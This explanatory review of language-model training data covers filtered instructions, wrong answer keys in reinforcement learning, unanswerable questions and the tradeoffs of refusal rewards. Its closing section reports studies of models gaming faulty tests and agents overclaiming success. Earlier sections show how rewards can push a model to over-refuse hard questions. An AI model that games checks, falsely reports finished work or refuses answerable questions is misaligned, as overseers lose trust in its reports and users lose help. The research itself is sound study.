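In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 examples. They started with 59,029 questions, mostly written by people, and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions, and added 384 from sources they trusted.

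The table compares the resulting dataset, s1K, with three alternatives. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The selected examples in s1K did better than a random 1,000 on every test, but not clearly better or worse than the full set. On AIME, s1K and the full set differ by one problem out of 30. Selection reduced training time from 394 GPU hours to 7, but the result doesn't show that the other 58,000 examples did any harm.

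s1K was not clean either, as a model that graded its solutions against the reference answers judged only 53.6% correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Some of the solutions marked wrong may have been right, because selecting questions that two models fail also favours questions with wrong reference answers.

Questions selected for one student can be a poor fit for another. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter student on the 893 s1K questions whose answers were easy to check. It averaged 44.6%, compared with 50.9% after training on 893 unfiltered generated questions. Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen most of the questions because a 32-billion-parameter model couldn't solve them. The smaller student probably failed many of them on every attempt, in which case it learned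 nothing from them.

A filter that removes questions also reduces coverage, the number of different problems left in the training set. Toshniwal and colleagues measured the effect of coverage with human-written questions and generated solutions. They kept the dataset at 256,000 examples and varied the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 6,500, which reduced the solutions per question from 256 to about 39. The student's accuracy on MATH problems was 10.5 percentage points higher with 6,500 questions than with 1,000.

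Guha and colleagues found less need for varied questions. In their science experiment, training on 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions gave an average score of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one answer to each of 31,600 questions. The findings are compatible if extra answers to the same question help at first and then stop helping somewhere beyond 16. A developer can therefore make up for some discarded questions by collecting more answers to the rest, up to a point.

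These student models are all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger student may need fewer examples of ordinary problems and may detect more flaws, so the balance between quantity and quality could shift either way.

### How good a verifier has to be

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically when an imperfect filter is good enough. In its model, each question has two possible answers, and a generator gives the wrong one with probability *p*. A verifier keeps a correct answer with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*. The student then trains on the examples the verifier kept.

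Of the original examples, a share (1 − *p*)*φ* survives with a correct answer and a share *pψ* survives with a wrong one. With unlimited data, the student learns perfectly if the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones among the survivors. This happens when *p* is below the breakdown point:

$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Above the breakdown point, the student learns the opposite of the truth. Without a filter, *φ* and *ψ* are both 1 and the breakdown point is one half. A verifier that rejects every wrong answer raises it to 1. A verifier that keeps 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

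Only the ratio of *ψ* to *φ* matters in this formula, so false rejections are harmless as long as the verifier rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. This follows from the assumption of unlimited data, under which discarding examples doesn't shrink the training set. The formula also implies that filtering is unnecessary when fewer than half of the answers are wrong. This fits the tolerance for errors found in *FLAMES* and *OpenMathInstruct-2*, but those experiments are well outside what the theory covers.

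The proof assumes two possible answers, a simple linear student, data with a particular statistical structure, and a verifier that judges each example independently. But mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and language models are not linear. The theory also covers only wrong answers to sound questions, and a contradictory question may have no right answer for the verifier to keep.

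Feng and colleagues also ran simulations with limited data. With a weak verifier, the student did best when trained on around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. One possible reason is that random noise outweighs the verifier's mistakes in a small sample, but those mistakes become the main source of error as the sample grows.

*φ* and *ψ* also depend on which generator the verifier is checking. In one experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries and different models selected the best ones for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection was about as good as a random one. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a student better than the original model. Measuring how often a filter keeps good and bad examples from the actual generator is therefore more informative than checking the filter model's benchmark scores.

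*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that train repeatedly on their own filtered output. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number instead of choosing between two answers, and allows the verifier to be biased. In this setting, whether filtering helps in the short term depends on how much data is generated, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it selects.

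### A cut-off that depends on the training budget

A developer with a limited dataset has to repeat examples to train for longer, and examples become less useful with repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that the best quality cut-off therefore depends on how long the model will train. The experiments used image-caption pairs, not instructions, to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

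The starting point is a common formula for a model's error after it has processed *n* examples, *an<sup>b</sup>* + *d*. Here *d* is the error that no amount of data removes, *a* is a constant, and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The paper adds the assumption that usefulness halves after every *τ* repetitions:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

*b*<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the value of *b* for an example the model has already seen *k* times. The researchers ranked 128 million image-caption pairs by quality and estimated *b* and *τ* separately for each of the best four tenths. The best tenth started with a *b* of −0.18 and the fourth best with −0.10. But after four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth best was on its first pass.

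From these estimates, the paper predicts that keeping only the best tenth of the data works best for training on up to about 100 million examples, counting repetitions, the best fifth for 100 to 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that. A separate comparison used a popular filter that keeps about 10% of the data. At 128 million examples, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points over no filtering, but beyond 450 million it did worse than no filtering. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, but each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

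These numbers don't carry over to instructions. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs in a batch, so a larger dataset also gives it more comparisons. The experiments used one batch size, and the researchers don't know whether the estimates hold for much larger datasets. Low-quality examples here are mostly captions that fit their images poorly, which may do less harm than wrong answer keys.

An invented example applies the same argument to generated instructions. The judge from the earlier worked example receives 1,000 instructions, of which 200 are flawed, and keeps 560 sound ones and 40 flawed ones. Suppose a sound instruction is worth 1 point to the student on the first pass, half a point on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. A flawed instruction is worth zero or a negative amount, which also halves with each pass. The table gives the total value of training on the filtered set,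 then on the unfiltered set.

| Examples processed | Flawed instruction worth 0 | Flawed instruction worth −1 | Flawed instruction worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 against 480 | 520 against 360 | 480 against 240 |
| 1,200 | 840 against 880 | 780 against 660 | 720 against 440 |
| 3,000 | 1,085 against 1,400 | 1,008 against 1,050 | 930 against 700 |

With a budget of 600 examples, filtering is better in every column, because the student sees each instruction at most once and only the share of sound instructions matters. If flawed instructions neither help nor harm the student, the unfiltered set becomes better once the budget exceeds 840 examples. If a flawed instruction harms the student as much as a sound one helps, the unfiltered set becomes better at about 2,560 examples.

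This judge removes 240 sound instructions and 160 flawed ones, so filtering is better at any budget if a flawed instruction does more than 1.5 times (240/160) as much harm as a sound one does good. For a judge that removed the same flawed instructions but only 80 sound ones, the break-even ratio would be 0.5.

The same calculation applies when every set gets the same number of passes, as in *FLAMES* and *CoT-Self-Instruct*. The filter then helps only if the instructions it rejects do more harm than good overall. Sound instructions differ in how much they teach the student. If a judge mostly rejects hard problems, and the student would learn most from those, the developer loses more than it would by rejecting the same number of sound instructions at random.

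## Experiments that train on flawed instructions deliberately

A filter changes several properties of a training set at once, including its size, difficulty and share of flawed instructions. To measure the effect of flaws alone, some researchers corrupt a known share of sound data and train a student model on the result. Most of them use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a flaw can waste computing time or teach the student something wrong.

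### One lucky match in sixteen

If the check rejects every attempt at an unsolvable task, all the advantages are zero, so the developer has wasted the attempts but the student learns nothing false from them.

Now suppose the task is "Find the area of a right triangle with one leg of 3". The generator based the task on the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, so it stored the answer 6. Fifteen of 16 attempts point out that the question lacks information, and one assumes the other leg is 4 and answers 6. As in the earlier calculation for a single match, the guess has an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the other 15 has about −0.26.

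By comparison, if eight of 16 attempts at a sound question succeed, each success has an advantage of +1. One lucky guess therefore carries almost half the weight of all eight successes combined. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the guess has an advantage of 0.94 and the eight successes total 4, so the guess carries just under a quarter of their weight.

Rare lucky matches also add up over a long run. If each attempt has a 1% chance of matching an arbitrary key, about 15% of groups contain a match, or six groups in 40 passes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments with tiny models on a toy task that required a rarely used tool. The expected number of groups with at least one success indicated whether a run would learn to use the tool, and a second success in the same group added little. Using the tool was correct in that task, but training rewards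 a guess that happens to match an arbitrary key in the same way.

A task that a student model never solves can still be useful if the task is sound. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) collected 98 mathematics problems with verified solutions that its student always failed. After receiving help based on stronger models' solutions, the student solved 78 of the problems at least once.

### A dataset that was less wrong than its label

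In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang (2026) showed in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of the keys in the supposedly all-wrong training set were right. The model trained on that set came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct keys on 500 MATH problems.

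The keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given to competition problems and that an automatic check had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the check didn't recognise a right answer written in a different format.

They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. A program compared the supposedly wrong keys with these lists, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program missed. The researchers inspected samples of GPT-5's verdicts and revised its prompt until a new sample of 100 contained no errors. This procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Some correct keys may remain, because if 16.4% were the true share of correct keys, a random sample of 20 keys would contain eight or more correct ones only about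 1% of the time.

Training on the remaining wrong keys instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on the MATH problems, 10 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. A student rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box did as well as one trained on the wrong keys, or better. Any improvement from the wrong keys may therefore have come from learning the format.

The student earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each. Performance fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

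Using random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys was even more harmful and left the student 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. One possible explanation is that training strongly reinforced the few answers that matched a key by chance, but Zhu and Kang didn't test this separately.

They also tried five training algorithms that other researchers had designed to reduce bias or instability. With half the keys wrong, none consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. One of the five was designed for noisy rewards, and they even gave it the true error rate.

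A second experiment used errors that already existed in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a test set that had also been corrected.

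Both versions of the data in the BIRD experiment had 600 examples, so the experiment measures the value of repairing flawed examples, not of dropping them. A filter that removed every flawed example would have left only 228, and the student might have done better or worse with those than with the original 600.

### Students that tolerate wrong keys

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that students tolerated a similar kind of error much better. They replaced correct keys with the student's own most common wrong answer. Most students did nearly as well with up to 30% of the keys wrong as with none. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but their performance on graph puzzles declined at 50%. Llama models' performance in mathematics and science also declined at 50%.

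Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tolerance. A student trained with wrong keys can score several points below one trained with correct keys and still do much better than before training. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the student solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could learn something from every remaining correct key. And if some of the replacement keys were right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang examined, the true error rates were lower than the stated ones.

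The student's earlier training strongly affected the results. Llama's reward during training was almost the same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it memorised answers. Its reasoning often didn't support its answer, even when the answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and about 43,500 worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. This model improved even with 70% of the keys wrong. The same preparation produced only modest gains when the solutions left out the reasoning.

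Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong answer keys that match the student's own mistakes gradually lower its accuracy. The worst errors are those the student can learn to trigger. In one experiment they describe, a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

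They also warn that much of the evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a student, 44 used Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of the problem from its first 60% for 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If Qwen has already memorised many test problems, almost any reward may appear to teach it mathematics. Zhu and Kang's tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the last update to their model.

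### Keys that no attempt matches

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in the 16-attempt example. They call a wrong key inactive if the student never produces it and active if the student sometimes does. They made inactive keys from text the student was unlikely to write, and active keys from wrong answers in the student's current attempts.

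The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 800 mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training. The "with repair" columns give results for a method that corrects keys during training.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with repair | Active | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
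| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active keys were more harmful at every level, and at 90% the student did worse than before training. Inactive keys also did more damage than one might expect from wasted attempts. In a larger experiment with 4,000 problems, half of them with inactive keys, the student scored 40.5%. It had about 2,000 problems with correct keys but did worse than the student in the table that had 720 problems with correct keys and 80 with inactive ones.

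A shortage of correct keys therefore can't explain the whole loss. Groups with no reward may also contribute, because they leave fewer informative attempts in each update and make the updates less reliable. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. An unsolvable task that always earns zero may harm training in addition to wasting computing time.

The repair method, Online Label Refinement, relies on the observation that the student's most common answer often becomes correct early in training, even for problems with wrong keys. After several passes, the method replaces a key with the most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and was also the most common in earlier passes. In the experiment with half the keys active and wrong, more than 90% of the answers chosen this way were correct.

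However, the method assumes that every problem has a correct answer. For the right triangle with legs 3 and 4 and an impossible perimeter of 15, the student's most common answer may be 6. If that answer becomes more frequent, the method will store it as the key and reward the student for ignoring the contradiction.

### The point at which learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition for a faulty check to teach the student anything at all. Suppose the check accepts a right attempt with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and a share *p* of the student's attempts are wrong. The average reward is then

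$$\bar r = t(1-p) + fp$$

A right attempt earns *t* on average, which exceeds the group's average by (*t* − *f*)*p*. A wrong attempt earns *f*, which falls short of the average by (*t* − *f*)(1 − *p*). After division by the standard deviation *σ*, the difference between their expected advantages is

$$\frac{(t-f)p + (t-f)(1-p)}{\sigma} = \frac{t-f}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

*J* is the rate at which the check accepts right attempts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If *J* is positive, right attempts become more common during training. If it is zero, training doesn't push accuracy in either direction, and if it is negative, the student gets worse. A check that accepts 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. The theory predicts that the student will need about twice as many steps as with a perfect check but will eventually reach the same accuracy.

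This condition differs from the breakdown point that Feng and colleagues derived for training on filtered answers, which depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Here, a student that is wrong 95% of the time can still improve, because the algorithm compares its attempts with each other. But if the student is always wrong (*p* = 1), the algorithm has no correct attempts to reinforce, and the student does not improve.

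To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and randomly changed some of the verdicts. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Noise also lowered the score reached after a fixed amount of training. According to Gupta and Joshi, students scored 20.8 without noise but 14.6 to 16.0 when *J* was 0.3. The score was lower when most of the errors were wrongly accepted attempts. Gupta and Joshi also describe a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, even though *J* was 0.4.

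A wrong answer key has a different effect from random errors in the verdicts. If the key for a triangle with an area of 6 says 12, the check rejects every right attempt and accepts some wrong ones. *J* is therefore negative for this question however long training lasts, or zero if the student never answers 12. The student can still improve overall if what it learns from sound questions carries over to this one. Yang and colleagues estimate that early training moves toward the right answers if the share of wrong keys is below

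$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

*G<sub>c</sub>* and *G<sub>n</sub>* are the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys, and *γ* measures how much progress on questions with correct keys helps with those that have wrong keys. If the sizes are equal and *γ* is 0.5, the limit is one third. The limit therefore depends on the student and the questions, which fits the varied results of these experiments. Supervised fine-tuning can tolerate more errors, as in *FLAMES*, where adding problems with mostly wrong solutions helped the student.

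### Questions that have no answer

The mathematics and programming experiments above changed the answer keys or verdicts but left the questions sound. An unsolvable question has no right answer to put in the key, unless the developer stores a refusal. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested the effect of training on unsolvable questions with refusals stored as the answers.

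The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable in one of five ways: deleting necessary information, making that information ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something not in the problem, or deleting the question itself. The model could choose the method or decline to change a problem. Two of the researchers reviewed samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes successful, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate, which shows how hard it is to confirm that a difficult problem has no answer.

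One original problem starts with the whole numbers from 1 up to an unknown limit. One number is erased, and the average of the others is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7, and the list runs from 1 to 69. The altered version doesn't say that the list starts at 1. A student with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which fits the list from 27 to 44. Both answers meet the altered problem's conditions, so it is underspecified.

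Standard training used about 40,000 problems from the original dataset, all with ordinary answer keys. Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell for all four models, by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set before training and 8% afterwards. Most models refused few of these questions before training, so the large percentage drops partly reflect low starting rates.

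These losses didn't require unanswerable questions in the training data. Standard training sometimes rewards a guess but never rewards "I don't know." Filtering out every flawed instruction therefore doesn't preserve a student's willingness to point out flaws.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares standard training with this mixture.

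| Student | Refused unanswerable mathematics | Refused unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

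Three of the four students learned to refuse, and they did so on factual questions too. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the 94% and 99% refusal rates don't show whether the students could tell unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones. The small mathematics model barely changed on unanswerable mathematics until the share reached 30%. A share of 1% had little effect on any student.

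Scores fell more on the harder AMC problems than on the easy GSM8K ones. The AMC test is short, so even averages over eight runs are imprecise. The small model also lost 10 points on AMC without learning to refuse unanswerable mathematics, so refusals may not explain all of the loss.

### A price for refusing too often

The reward itself may encourage students to refuse hard questions. Shi and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question or a refusal of an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the student thinks a question is unanswerable with probability *u*, and would answer it correctly with probability *c* if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*c* on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing pays if

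$$\frac{u}{1-u} > c$$

If 10% of the questions are unanswerable and the student has no other clue to which ones, it should refuse any question that it would get right less than 11% of the time. If half are unanswerable, it should refuse whenever it isn't certain of answering correctly. The results for a 50% share fit this pattern. Compared with training on answerable questions alone, average accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

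When Peng and colleagues trained a student on UnsolvableQA, the dataset of planted contradictions and impossible puzzles, they subtracted half a point if it called a solvable problem unsolvable. With this penalty, refusing earns more than answering on average only if *u*/(1 − *u*) exceeds *c* + 0.5, so a student in a set with 10% unsolvable problems would need some evidence of a flaw before refusing. They also let the student respond that a problem was beyond its abilities, so that it could distinguish problems that were too hard from those with no solution. This response earned a reward when the share of correct attempts was below a threshold that rose during training, and a penalty when it was above.

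The training set had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, most of them puzzles. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three trained versions had 120 training steps.

| Training | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| Solvable problems only | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Both kinds | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Both kinds, with the penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |
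| Both kinds, with the penalty, 320 steps | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Peng and colleagues highlight the rise from 43.4% to 69.4% on solvable problems, but ordinary practice on such problems could account for more than half of it. Adding unsolvable problems contributed about 3 points, and the penalty 2. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, the unsolvable problems don't seem to have harmed the student's ability to solve the others.

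Most of the gains on solvable problems came from puzzles. On AIME problems, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 69.6%. Recognition of contradictions in AIME problems rose from 14.8% to 40.4%, so the student still missed most of them.

Training only on solvable problems improved Qwen3-4B's recognition of unsolvable problems but reduced Llama3-8B's from 34.6% to 4.1%, even as Llama3-8B's accuracy on solvable problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%. When training included unsolvable problems and a penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable, Llama3-8B recognised 46.3% of unsolvable problems and solved 40.1% of solvable ones. Using the penalty without unsolvable examples reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's recognition of unsolvable problems from 68.8% to 4.2%, because the model had learned that calling a problem unsolvable could only lower its score.

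### Drop, repair or keep

A developer who finds a flawed instruction can drop it, repair it, or keep it with "this cannot be answered" as the right response. The best choice depends on the flaw and on how sure the developer is that it exists.

A sound question with a wrong reference answer is worth repairing. Labelling it unanswerable would replace one wrong answer with another, and dropping it would lose a good question. Gupta and Joshi found that the only remedy that had worked for wrong reference answers was checking them again.

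Keeping unsolvable questions and labeling them unanswerable teaches the student to refuse them, which dropping them cannot do, but it requires more certainty that the questions are unsolvable. In the earlier worked example, a solvability judge flagged 160 flawed instructions and 240 sound ones. Dropping all 400 wastes the sound ones. Labeling them all unanswerable would be worse, because 60% of the new labels would train the student to refuse sound questions. In the dataset that Shi and colleagues made, at most about 13% of the questions labeled unanswerable were sound.

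Planted flaws are more suitable for teaching a student model to notice flawed questions than questions that a filter rejects, because the developer knows what changed and can include the sound version of the same question. The student then can't earn the reward by refusing every question of a certain type and has to notice the missing or conflicting condition.

For open-ended tasks, "this cannot be answered" is often too vague a label. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes tasks that ask for conclusions the evidence can't support. Each task has a list of what an honest response must include and which claims it must avoid. In an early version of a task about vitamin D, the list only ruled out overstating the benefit, so a response passed even though it confidently denied any effect on mortality. The evidence was insufficient for that conclusion too. The researchers then changed the list to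 penalise unsupported claims in both directions.

### Impossible tasks and faked success

An impossible task wastes attempts, and if the check can be fooled, it can also reinforce cheating. Suppose 15 honest attempts fail and one exploits a fault in the test. The cheating attempt gets the full advantage of +3.87, just as a lucky guess would. On a solvable task with the same fault, if eight of the 16 attempts succeeded honestly and one succeeded by cheating, each of those nine would get an advantage of about +0.88. The impossible task therefore reinforces cheating more strongly, and it has no honest successes to reinforce as well.

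Researchers have used flawed tasks to produce cheating on purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained student models on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect and exploitable, and used a version with the loopholes closed to train models that didn't cheat. Another part of the experiment used about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but they didn't prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to cheat.

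Unintended flaws can have similar effects. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on a filtered set of terminal tasks with training on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from an unfiltered generated collection. The student did worse when trained on the random tasks. Some of them rewarded agents for using leaked answers or for skipping work that the test didn't check, while others rejected work that deserved a reward. The comparison includes several kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show how much harm came from impossible tasks alone.

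Difficulty and long training also seem to encourage shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models worked on logic tasks whose check they could pass without finding the general rule. Shortcuts were rare on basic tasks and much more common on hard ones. Olmo 3 took none, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, took some. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that cheating develops most easily when honest rewards are scarce. Even a solvable task can lead to cheating if the student almost never solves it honestly.

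In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern inside models. They identified a signal in three models' internal activity that rises when a task is going badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing the signal moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further made the model mistake failed tests for successes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was similar before cheating and before honest failure. The experiments used models that were already trained, so they don't show that impossible training tasks caused the behaviour.

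Agents can also fake success in their reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents often leave requested work unfinished and report on it misleadingly. One explanation it suggests is that training rewards the appearance of completion, so an honest report of partial work may score lower than a false claim to have finished. A developer who keeps impossible tasks in training would therefore need a check that rewards accurate reports of failure but not false claims of success.
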